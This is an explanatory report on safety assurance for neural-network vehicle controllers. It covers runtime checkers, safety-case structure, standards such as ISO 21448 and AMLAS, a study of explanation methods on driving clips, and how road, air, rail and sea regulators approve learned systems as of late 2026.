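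Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, because a stationary car can block traffic and ambulances, and Cruise had already clashed with the city over both. But doing it automatically was dangerous because the software could be wrong about what the car had hit. A short wait would probably have caused little harm in comparison.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers all 950 copies of the driverless software. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, and said that with its update the car would have remained stationary. Cruise had driven just over five million miles at the time of the accident, too few to reliably reveal such a rare defect. Engineers therefore have to test a fallback deliberately, in the confused situations where it will operate.

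### Can engineers ignore how the network works?

Runtime assurance uses a checker to block a neural network's unsafe commands. If the checker blocks all of them, engineers shouldn't need to explain why the network issued them. Hobbs and colleagues say that an assured checker guarantees safety whatever the main controller does, provided that the real vehicle behaves like the model used to design the checker.

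The argument is strong when simple sensors can measure everything the checker needs. A ground collision system can work from the aircraft's position and speed, a terrain map and a well-tested model of how the aircraft climbs. A checker for the braking controller could measure the gap and closing speed by radar. In such cases engineers can treat the network as a black box, at least for the hazards the envelope covers.

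In a city, a checker usually has to know where the pedestrians are, and it often gets this from another neural network. If that network misses a pedestrian, the RSS calculation can be correct but leave that pedestrian out. Engineers therefore have to validate the perception network as carefully as they would have validated the planner, including any shortcuts it has learned and its behaviour in fog and glare. End-to-end planners make it even harder to keep the checker separate from the planner, because a checker that takes its object positions from inside the planner can inherit the planner's mistakes.

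A checker can reduce this dependence by requiring less information from perception. In the Cruise collision, the software repeatedly lost track of the pedestrian but still detected that something occupied the road ahead, which triggered the braking. A check for occupied space doesn't require the software to recognise a person. However, it can't predict that someone on the pavement is about to step out, and in this case the braking came too late to prevent the impact.

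A poor network is a problem even with a reliable checker, because every intervention exposes passengers and other road users to the risks of the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance doesn't replace some confidence in the main controller. Local checks can contribute to that confidence and help engineers find causes of failure shared by the planner and the monitor. For example, they can add glare to the same images for both and count how often both fail.

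## What place can explanations have in a safety case?

A developer may have attribution maps, robustness proofs, simulation results, crash figures and a runtime checker, but someone still has to show how together they support the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A safety case does this with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Rules for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require one (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*).

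### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement about the system that could be false, such as "the car doesn't hit a slower car ahead". Evidence is a record of what somebody measured, tested or proved. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually by dividing a broad claim into narrower ones until each can be tested. An assumption is a claim that the developer accepts without support. The context limits where the argument applies, for example to the operational design domain.

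Many developers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which calls claims "goals" and items of evidence "solutions". *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a newer framework also built on claims, arguments and evidence. Under either framework, the evidence normally makes the top claim probable without proving it, so reviewers look for ways the claim could be false even if all the evidence is correct.

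UL 4600, a US standard on safety cases for autonomous vehicles, sets two conditions for a valid argument. Evidence must support every claim, and that evidence must rest on objective facts (Kelly, 2026, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*). The second condition is harder for explanations to meet, because an attribution map may not be faithful to the network.

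### A fragment for the braking controller

Suppose a developer claims that a car with the braking controller doesn't hit a slower car when it starts 19 to 21 m behind it, with a closing speed of 9.5 to 10.5 m/s. The developer assumes that the car ahead holds its speed, that the brakes deliver exactly what the controller commands, and that the sensors make no errors. The argument divides the claim in two:

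- Claim 1: the car avoids a collision if the brake light ahead is lit.
- Claim 2: the car avoids a collision if the brake light ahead has failed.

Reachability analysis supports claim 1, because the gap never falls below 9.2 m. Claim 2 is false, because the cars touch after about 3.3 seconds in the standard scene. Narrowing the context wouldn't help, because the developer can't stop other people from driving with broken bulbs. Adding the runtime checker would help, because its backup brakes hard enough in time. Claim 2 would then depend on the checker's radar and the backup instead of the network, and the developer would need evidence that both work.

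The table shows what local checks of the standard scene can contribute.

| Local check | Result | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, 20 m baseline | Brake light 4, closing speed 2, gap 0 | Compared with that baseline, the brake light accounts for two thirds of the command | The controller ignores the gap |
| Intervention | Switching off the light lowers the command from 6 to 2 m/s² | This command depends heavily on the light | The car is safe whenever the light works |
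| Local robustness proof | Small sensor errors change the command by at most 0.2 m/s² | Such errors hardly affect this command | The command is strong enough |
| Abductive explanation | The light and the gap together guarantee at least 3 m/s² | The car keeps braking this hard if the closing speed alone varies between 0 and 20 m/s | Braking at 3 m/s² prevents a collision |

None of these checks directly supports claim 1 or claim 2. The intervention is still useful, because without it the developer might never have thought to split the claim according to the state of the brake light.

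The robustness result can also help if the developer combines it with a model of the car's motion. In this controller, the closing speed and the gap always have the same weights, so the limit of 0.2 m/s² holds in every scene, as long as the brake-light input is correct. Braking that is too weak by 0.2 m/s² for two seconds reduces the gap by at most ½ × 0.2 × 2² = 0.4 m. The guaranteed gap in claim 1 therefore shrinks from 9.2 m to 8.8 m, and the developer can assume that sensor errors are small instead of assuming that the sensors are perfect. For a large network, the developer would need a proof that covers every scene in the approach.

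### What the road-vehicle documents cover

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, such as a broken circuit or a programming error. It requires a safety case argument. MISRA, an automotive software body, first published guidance for such arguments in 2019 and extended it in *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024). But a network can brake too weakly even when the hardware has no fault and the software computes exactly what the weights specify.

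ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers that case. It concerns hazards from functional insufficiencies, meaning that the specification was inadequate or that the system performs inadequately without being broken. The braking controller's response to a failed bulb on another car is an example. The standard excludes faults covered by ISO 26262 but includes foreseeable misuse and remote assistance that can lead to hazards, so the remote assistant's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin would fall within its scope.

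The division is less clear for learned controllers than for hand-written software. If somebody labels a thousand stopped cars as moving and the network learns to drive into them, one engineer could call this a development mistake and another a performance insufficiency. The developer must address it either way, because ISO states that acceptable safety requires the absence of unreasonable risk from both failures and insufficiencies.

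ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less consensus to publish than a full ISO standard. ISO/PAS 8800 describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to support a safety claim. ISO says the document focuses on machine learning in general and doesn't detail specific methods such as deep neural networks. In October 2025 ISO listed ISO 21448 for revision, and in February 2026 it listed ISO/PAS 8800 as well.

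The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) still listed how far certification needs explanations as an open question. ISO 21448 now recommends analysing how a machine learning component reaches its decisions, to show that they depend on relevant data and not on artefacts. Developers can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion, according to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024). This gives explanations a formal place in the process but doesn't settle which explanations are good enough.

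### The six stages of AMLAS

The ISO documents leave much of the argument to the developer. AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning, provides reusable argument templates for a learned component. Paterson and colleagues illustrate its six stages with a network that detects stop signs.

| Stage | What the developer argues | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component has the right safety requirements | Detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames within 80 m |
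| 2. Requirements | The requirements are in a form that suits machine learning | Reach a combined accuracy score of 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs from images for a car that will drive in the UK |
| 4. Learning | The network and training method are suitable | Choose a network that balances missed signs against false ones |
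| 5. Verification | The network meets its requirements on new data | Find the fog density at which it fails |
| 6. Deployment | The requirements still hold in the vehicle | Repeat the tests after rounding the weights for the car's computer |

Translating a safety need into a number is a weak point in any such argument. If the 95% requirement is an average over all frames, a detector could meet it while missing one stop sign in 20 completely, provided it detected the others in every frame. The car would then drive through a junction without stopping. A requirement for each sign would be safer, for example that the network must detect it in several frames before the car has to start braking.

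Proofs about the network enter the argument in the fifth stage. Alongside the proof, the template requires the developer to justify that the proved property captures the intent of the safety requirement, and that the mathematical model represents the real network and its surroundings. Paterson and colleagues mention local robustness as a property that software can prove, but warn that it may not correspond to anything meaningful on the road. None of their templates calls for an attribution map or any other explanation. A developer could still use one, for instance to support the claim that the training data are suitable.

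AMLAS covers the machine learning component, so developers have to combine it with guidance for the whole vehicle. It focuses mainly on supervised learning for perception and prediction. Paterson and colleagues say that reinforcement learning needs further work and that large language models are not their primary concern. AMLAS therefore fits a sign detector much better than a vision-language-action model.

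### Matching explanations to the evidence required

Priyadershi and colleagues examined which kinds of explanation can provide the evidence that AMLAS and the three ISO documents require. They derived 19 criteria from the four texts and assigned them to seven stages of a vehicle's development and use. For hazard identification, for example, an explanation must include a directed chain from cause to effect, the size of the effect, some control for other influences, and a list of triggering conditions. For incident investigation, it must locate the fault, separate its root cause from symptoms, classify the trigger as known or unknown, and help update the safety case.

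They then scored six types of explanation by the form of their output, regardless of its accuracy. SHAP fails the criterion for a directed chain because it returns a ranking, which has no arrows. A structural causal model passes because it is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and formulas for how each effect depends on its causes. Causal tracing, the other causal method, follows how an effect spreads.

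| Type of explanation | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons from the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

To compare the types at each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues gave 2 points for a satisfied criterion and 1 for a partly satisfied one, then calculated

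gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / highest possible score

The paper considers causal methods necessary at a stage if they lead the best alternative by at least 30%. In hazard identification, the structural causal model scored 8 out of 8 and the best alternative, counterfactuals, scored 3, a lead of 5/8, or 62.5%. The lead was 50% in both data management and incident investigation. At the other four stages, causal methods tied with other methods on safety requirements, verification and runtime monitoring, and scored lower than written reasons on model development, which had only one criterion.

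Lowering any single score by one step leaves all three gaps above 30%. Current practice looks very different. Priyadershi and colleagues found neither structural causal models nor causal tracing at any stage in two surveys of explanation methods for automated driving.

### The test on 1,996 driving clips

An explanation can take the right form and still have incorrect content. Priyadershi and colleagues tried three of the six types on data from one NVIDIA driving model, which had processed 1,996 recorded clips. Each clip had a clean version and 39 degraded versions, which covered seven kinds of degradation at various strengths.

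Software inferred the arrows in the structural causal model by testing which quantities in the data stay related after allowing for the others. In all ten random divisions of the data, it linked brightness, darkness and noise to shifts in the planned path. It never found a link for fog, motion blur, rain or blocked sensors at the strict significance threshold of 0.01. It found a link for fog at 0.05, but still found none for the other three at 0.10. Those three were hard for the test to detect because they had smaller effects and were absent from at least 92% of the data rows.

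A much simpler calculation detected all seven by comparing the path planned from the clean images with the path planned from the degraded ones. Priyadershi and colleagues call this method correlational, but it measures the effect of an intervention, because the degraded images differ from the clean ones only in what researchers did to them. The result is therefore good evidence that a direct experiment can outperform a causal graph fitted to the same data, but it does little to show that correlation can outperform causal analysis.

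SHAP here explained a separate model that predicted how far the path would shift, not the driving model itself. The separate model accounted for only about 12% of the variation in unseen clips. When the path shifted but the driving model's written reason stayed the same, SHAP ranked the responsible degradation among its top five features 52.9% of the time.

In one of these cases, the car was slowly approaching a stop signal in images that were too bright. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the causal model identified a symptom instead of the cause. The written reason didn't change, but we can infer little from this because the researchers had selected cases with unchanged reasons. Among the quarter of degraded images with the largest path shifts, part of the reason changed in 48.4%.

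Results were worst on the test most relevant to incident investigation, in which software had to infer the type of degradation from its later effects, much as an investigator works backwards from an accident. It was right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common type. Causal methods therefore gave no usable diagnosis in this test, although they lead the comparison of forms at this stage by 50%.

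### What "cause" means in a standard

The verdicts also depend on how people read the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues interpret "cause" in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who separates questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. ISO/PAS 8800 gives their reading some support, because it lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among its techniques. But ISO's draft of that document groups its definitions under "Root cause-, error- and failure-related definitions", which is the ordinary vocabulary of failure analysis.

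Under the engineering reading, the required chain for the braking controller could have four steps: a bulb fails on the car ahead, the controller relies too much on brake lights, it commands only 2 m/s², and the cars collide. An engineer can write this chain down after switching off the brake-light input and calculating the approach, without explanation software that outputs it. The standards require a safety analysis, but engineers can build one from several kinds of evidence. They have to establish cause and effect, and a structural causal model is one of several ways to do that.

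Priyadershi and colleagues identify five criteria as their own formal versions of what the clauses imply. Removing all five is a harsher test than changing one score, but the published totals show that the gap would still be at least 50% for data management and 33% for incident investigation. For hazard identification, it could fall to 25%, just below the threshold. The ranking of methods is therefore fairly stable, though it still depends on the assumption that the explanation itself must contain the chain.

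The paper describes SHAP too broadly when it places it among the methods that can reveal only associations. That is right for versions that average over matching recorded scenes, but Kernel SHAP usually fills in inputs independently, which is an intervention on the network's inputs. It is not an intervention on the world, where braking by the car ahead would both light its brake lamp and raise the closing speed. A developer can use Kernel SHAP scores as evidence about the controller's computation, but not about what happens in traffic. Even if SHAP were given full marks for the size of an effect, the gap in hazard identification would still be at least 37.5%, because its output would lack arrows showing which variables cause which.

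The authors, all NVIDIA employees, also assigned every score themselves. They propose that two or three outside raters repeat the scoring without seeing the original results, and promise to downgrade any verdict that these raters dispute. Until somebody does this, the comparison is most useful as a checklist that helps engineers notice when a method can't answer their question, before they spend weeks improving its output.

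### What certification experts expect

Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland who knew about both explanation methods and certification. One group expected explanations to have little influence on certification, because performance thresholds already exist or because explanations of complex systems can't be reliable and complete enough. The other group, which included people who had used explanations successfully, saw them as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal proofs.

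In the summary of the interviews, eight experts expected explanation methods to have a medium impact on certification, three expected a low impact and three a low to medium one. One expected a medium to high impact, and nobody expected a high one. The researchers recruited the experts from their own networks, so we can't infer from these numbers how common each view is. The experts' reasons are more informative. Several had found errors or biases with explanation methods, for example in an image application. Other projects failed because users couldn't understand the explanations, or because nobody knew enough about the subject to check the patterns the software found.

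An attribution map can be wrong even if the manufacturer is honest and follows the procedure, and two of the experts raised this as a problem for the whole safety case. Certifiers have so far checked whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, and assumed that the evidence is correct. With attribution maps, either the manufacturer has to guarantee that the map is right, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or the certifier has to examine how the software produced it and would need expertise in explanation methods as well as in vehicles.

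Another expert pointed out that testers of ordinary software assume, usually without writing it down, that one test case can represent a whole class of similar ones and that a competent programmer doesn't make errors that look random. Both assumptions are doubtful for a neural network. A controller that handles one wet road correctly may fail on another that looks the same to a person, so a safety case that relies on a few representative tests should state and defend the assumption that they represent similar cases.

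Some of the experts' scepticism would apply to any evidence about a neural network. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse why safety arguments for autonomous AI systems are more uncertain than those for conventional ones in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*. They propose extending conventional methods, and claim only that combining these extensions may partly close the gaps. A better explanation method could remove one source of doubt, but the safety argument would still depend on a complete list of hazards and a realistic description of the traffic.

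### Turning an explanation into evidence

Explanations are more useful for finding problems than for showing that there are none. If an attribution map highlights a red shop awning, and the car brakes less when an engineer edits the awning out of the image, the engineer has found a defect. But the controller may still react to awnings even if a hundred maps highlight nothing suspicious, because the maps may misrepresent what the controller responds to, or the hundred scenes may contain no awning.

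The developer can turn a suspicion raised by an attribution map into a claim that a test could refute, such as "red objects other than brake lights don't make the controller brake". To test it, the developer draws 3,000 scenes at random from the operational design domain, adds a red object to each, and checks whether the braking command rises by more than 0.5 m/s². If it never does, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than one in 1,000 such scenes. The safety case relies on this result, while the map's role is to help the developer choose the test.

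The developer still has to defend the assumptions that the edited objects affect the network as real ones would, that the scenes represent the roads where the car will drive, and that the tested weights are those in the car, even after an update. The claim covers only one suspected cue, so the developer needs other evidence for the rest of the car's behaviour.

Experience on the road can weaken the claim later. Kelly's method updates the confidence in a safety argument while the system operates. It uses subjective logic, which records belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately, so a claim with little evidence looks different from one with strong evidence both for and against it. If a car in service brakes hard for a red awning, the developer has to lower the confidence in the claim about red objects and reconsider every broader claim that depends on it.

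## What do regulators of road, air, rail and sea transport require?

A developer's safety case has to convince someone outside the company. The law determines who that is, what evidence they can demand, and whether the developer must explain how the network reaches its decisions. No general AI law settles these questions for vehicles. The EU's AI Act of June 2024 largely leaves cars, trains, marine equipment and aircraft to sector-specific laws, although lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they revise those laws.

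### Road: the UN rules

In the EU, Japan and many other places, a public authority must approve a new model before the manufacturer can sell it, a procedure called type approval. In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle standards approved the first global rules for automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, UN Regulation 185, is binding on the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, is a template that countries such as the US, China and Canada can choose to turn into national law.

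Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early November 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted and takes effect six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

The rules cover systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain, from Level 3 upwards. At Level 3, a person must take over when prompted, while a Level 4 system must reach a safe state without help. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence consists of a safety case, results from simulation, track and road tests, and an audited safety management system (the company's procedures for finding and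 controlling risks). After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report serious events.

A co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules (*Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This matters for a fault like the braking controller's. A fixed test could place a car with a dead brake light in front of the vehicle and check whether the vehicle stops. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer has to think of this case itself, and the authority has to notice if the manufacturer missed it.

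The benchmark of a competent and careful driver is also open to interpretation. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine what such a driver would achieve. No single approach is presumed better, so two manufacturers could meet different standards. A favourable comparison with the average human driver, like the one in the insurers' study of Waymo, wouldn't be enough.

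The approval authority reviews the safety case or, in countries that use the template, a designated assessor does. It is doubtful that they have the expertise. According to a proposal put to the UN forum in March 2025, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI. In September 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them.

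### Explanations, updates and monitoring under the UN rules

*Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US highway safety regulator NHTSA, lists the draft regulation's contents as driving performance, interaction with users, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring. The list does not include an explanation of the neural network, although a manufacturer could include one in its safety case.

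Japan raised the question in October 2026 in a paper that, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists three concerns about end-to-end systems. Outsiders can see little of how the system decides, its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed to identify the issues first and then consider whether such systems need their own requirements. The group responsible has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. Its terms of reference call for performance-based, technology-neutral rules, so a duty to explain neural networks in particular would fit them badly.

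Attribution maps would do little to address two of Japan's three concerns. Investigators need the recorded sensor data, the exact weights and any random seeds to reproduce a decision. They can then run the network again, change one input at a time and see which changes alter the decision. A rule on what the car must record would help them more than a rule requiring an explanation, and it could stay technology-neutral.

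Regulators have also not settled how to handle updates. A working paper on AI in vehicles, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained network as a new version that needs verification, validation and assessment again. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that authorities check how a manufacturer manages its data, training and changes, partly so that they needn't re-approve each model update. But a company with careful procedures can still release a harmful update. After Waymo's release of August 2025, its cars drove past school buses, which is a reason to keep testing the product as well as checking the manufacturer's procedures.

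Monitoring after approval is meant to catch what the safety case missed. In October 2026, the European Commission presented work on warning measures, based on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time to a possible collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. Both measures are useful for spotting tailgating or late braking but, like an envelope of safe distances, would have revealed nothing about the school buses.

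Many carmakers will buy a learned controller instead of training one. In October 2026, the UK government and its vehicle approval agency considered whether a supplier could get a driving system approved separately from the car. This would avoid assessing the same network again for every car model. But the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and it could be unclear who is legally responsible when the system and the car don't work well together.

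### Road: the EU, the UK and China

EU Regulation 2022/1426 has set rules for fully automated vehicles since August 2022. According to a recital, the systems are so complex that performance requirements and tests need supplementing, so manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. An annex gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this directly takes 30 million hours without a death, so before launch a manufacturer has to rely on argument and simulation. National approval authorities check the documents and run tests.

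In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It allows the transport secretary to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and requires the government to write safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act regulates how the vehicle drives and who is responsible for it, but does not require an explanation of its software. Much of the detail depends on secondary rules. As of June 2025, the government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the whole system in place in the second half of 2027.

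China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. Manufacturers must assure safety throughout the product's life and carry out simulation, field and road tests, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). IGARR's *China* (March 2026) lists both a safety case assessment and conformity tests. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national rules build on the UN template and add more detailed provisions.

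Under one such provision, if the user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, or at least in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. An inspector can test this on a track. However, the Cruise collision showed that pulling over can be dangerous when the car misjudges its surroundings.

### Road: the United States

The US has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterwards. No federal safety standard for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. A company can therefore put a learned controller in an otherwise compliant car without first showing a federal regulator any evidence, though some states, such as California, require permits.

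At the end of July 2026, NHTSA announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that it would speed up work on the first performance standards. It will fund a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for them, so binding standards are probably still years away. In the same announcement, NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. Zoox needed an exemption because its vehicles don't comply with existing standards, many of which assume a human driver.

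US law makes it hard to copy the UN approach. The announcement refers to the Vehicle Safety Act's "strict objectivity requirements", which in practice call for tests that give the same result whoever runs them, but two competent assessors can disagree about a safety case. A planned rule described by the law firm Sidley is more typical of US standards, because it would set requirements for how vehicles without human drivers detect test cylinders. Such a test is fair and repeatable, but a developer can train a network to pass it, and passing is weak evidence that the network can detect children.

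Other parts of the US system could move closer to the UN rules. In a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for mandatory safety management systems. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017. The proposed topics include safety cases, remote assistance and validation, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027.

### Air: learning assurance

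Aviation authorities approve software largely by checking how its developers specified, wrote and tested it. For neural networks, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an equivalent called learning assurance. Cima and colleagues describe it as a process shaped like a W. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and verification coming up the right. Learning adds a second V in the middle:

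- Developers collect and label data that meet stated requirements, and decide how they will choose between networks.
- They train candidates, select one, and evaluate it on test data that played no part in training.
- They convert the network for the aircraft's computer and check its performance again, because the conversion can change its outputs.
- An independent check establishes that the data were suitable and that the developers used them correctly.

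In this scheme, explanations serve both learning assurance and the interaction between people and the machine, and EASA's concept paper of March 2024 sets separate objectives for each. For developers, certifiers and investigators, the applicant identifies who needs an explanation and why, then documents the methods that provide it. Explanations for crews must be clear, arrive in time and help the pilot judge whether the system's output is appropriate.

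Developers, investigators and pilots may need different explanations of the same system. Cima and colleagues give the example of a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. A developer might use attribution maps to find out whether the network responds to the horizon instead of the aircraft. An investigator needs recordings to reproduce a missed detection. A pilot with a few seconds to act needs to know where the other aircraft is and how certain the detection is, and an attribution map would only distract them.

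EASA's objectives come closer to requiring explanations than anything in the road rules, but they were still guidance in 2024. They leave the choice of explanation method to the applicant, and a certifier would still have to ask for evidence that the chosen method's output is faithful. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first formal regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI.

Two industry standards bodies, SAE in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing a process standard for certifying aircraft products that contain AI, designated ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It was due at the end of 2024 but had not appeared by January 2025 (Thomas and Conrad, 2025, *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*). Without an accepted standard, applicants have to agree with the authority on what evidence is sufficient for each project.

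### Rail: EN 50716 and safe.trAIn

Railway software in Europe follows EN 50716, published in 2023. The standard mentions AI, but Thomas and Conrad point out that it gives no guidance on when developers may use AI or how to implement and certify it. The standard also calls for developers to trace requirements to code and measure how much of the code their tests cover, but an assessor can learn little about a neural network from either.

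Under a 2013 EU regulation, a developer can show that a railway risk is acceptable by following an established code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. No generally accepted code exists for safety-critical machine learning. Driverless metros are a poor comparison for regional trains because metro tracks are protected, while a regional train may meet people, cars or fallen trees. The developer therefore has to estimate the risk explicitly. An independent body assesses the result, and the EU's railway agency or a national authority authorises the train.

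The German project safe.trAIn worked out a safety argument for driverless regional trains. Its target was at most a 1% probability that the system fails when needed. By the rule of three, about 300 independent encounters with obstacles without a failure would support that target with 95% confidence. Running that many encounters is feasible on a test track, but 300 frames of the same obstacle don't count as 300 encounters, and the encounters have to represent the line where the train will run.

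The available figures for human train drivers, the obvious benchmark, lead to conflicting safety targets. Assuming one human error in 1,000 hours leads to a demanding target. But a 2024 study cited by Thomas and Conrad found that drivers can prevent only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. Trains take so long to stop that a driver may see an obstacle and still hit it. Matching human results could therefore be too easy, and would be weak evidence of how well the system detects obstacles.

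The project's safety argument combines five elements:

- development processes adapted to perception
- unconventional forms of redundancy in the system's design
- sufficient understanding of what causes the system's behaviour
- tests with real and simulated data
- monitoring in operation, including for unfamiliar inputs

The third element includes explanations in the argument, but only as one part of five. Thomas and Conrad suggest a more ambitious use, in which the operational design domain is divided into many small ones, such as one with a person beside the track at dusk, and each has its own requirement. Explanation methods would then identify which parts of the network help to meet each requirement, partly restoring the link between requirement and software.

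Dividing the domain is useful because it forces developers to check that their data and tests cover each small domain. Tracing requirements to parts of the network is much less certain, because the explanations may not be faithful. An assessor could ask the developer to show that suppressing the identified units lowers performance only in the corresponding small domain.

Thomas and Conrad don't expect a network alone to reach the safety level most critical uses need. They would add conventional checkers, a second, different network, and comparisons with maps and satellite positions. As in cars, the extra components help only if they don't fail for the same reason as the first network.

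### Sea: a voluntary code and private rules

Rules for international shipping are at an earlier stage. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, issued interim guidelines for trials of autonomous ships in June 2019. Under the timetable it set in June 2025, a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships was due in May 2026, and a mandatory code was to follow by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032. Drafts of the code, which is goal-based, call for a risk assessment, a defined operational envelope and fallback states for when the ship leaves that envelope. They do not call for an explanation of a neural network's decisions.

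The flag state, the country where a ship is registered, decides whether the evidence is good enough. It often delegates technical checks to a classification society, a private organisation that writes rules for ships and inspects them. The Norwegian society DNV published guidance on autonomous and remotely operated ships in 2018. In 2023 it published DNV-RP-0671, a recommended practice for assuring systems that contain AI, which covers the whole system around the AI as well as the model. The practice is voluntary unless a contract or an authority requires it, so two ships with similar software may have to meet different requirements.

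### Why the sectors differ

The table compares the position in early November 2026.

| Sector | Evidence before operation | Explanation of the network | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, UN rules (not yet in force) | Safety case, safety management, tests | No specific requirement | Approval authority or designated assessor |
| Road, US | Compliance with general vehicle standards | No federal requirement | The manufacturer, with NHTSA investigating afterwards |
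| Air, EU | Ordinary certification, with learning assurance as guidance | Guidance asks for one where someone needs it | EASA |
| Rail, EU | Risk assessment and safety case | No specific requirement | Independent assessor and authorising body |
| Sea | Risk assessment, mostly under voluntary guidance | No specific requirement | Flag state, often through a classification society |

Much of the difference between sectors comes from how each approved machines before neural networks. Aviation and rail software standards require developers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Developers can't trace requirements to a neural network's weights in the same way, and explanation methods appear to offer a substitute. Road vehicle approval grew out of physical tests of brakes, lights and crash protection, so regulators can test whether a car stops without examining the network's weights.

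An airline pilot who receives advice from a network has to decide whether to follow it, so the quality of the network's explanation of its advice directly affects safety. In a driverless taxi, the nearest equivalent to the pilot is a remote assistant. The assistant's mistake about the school bus in Austin suggests that road regulators should pay more attention to what remote assistants see.

The amount of operating experience also differs between types of transport. Robotaxi fleets drive enough miles that monitoring them in service can realistically provide evidence. Aircraft makers can't wait for accidents to reveal a fault, because a single crash may kill hundreds of people. Autonomous ships are few and often built to individual designs, so experience with one supports only limited conclusions about another.
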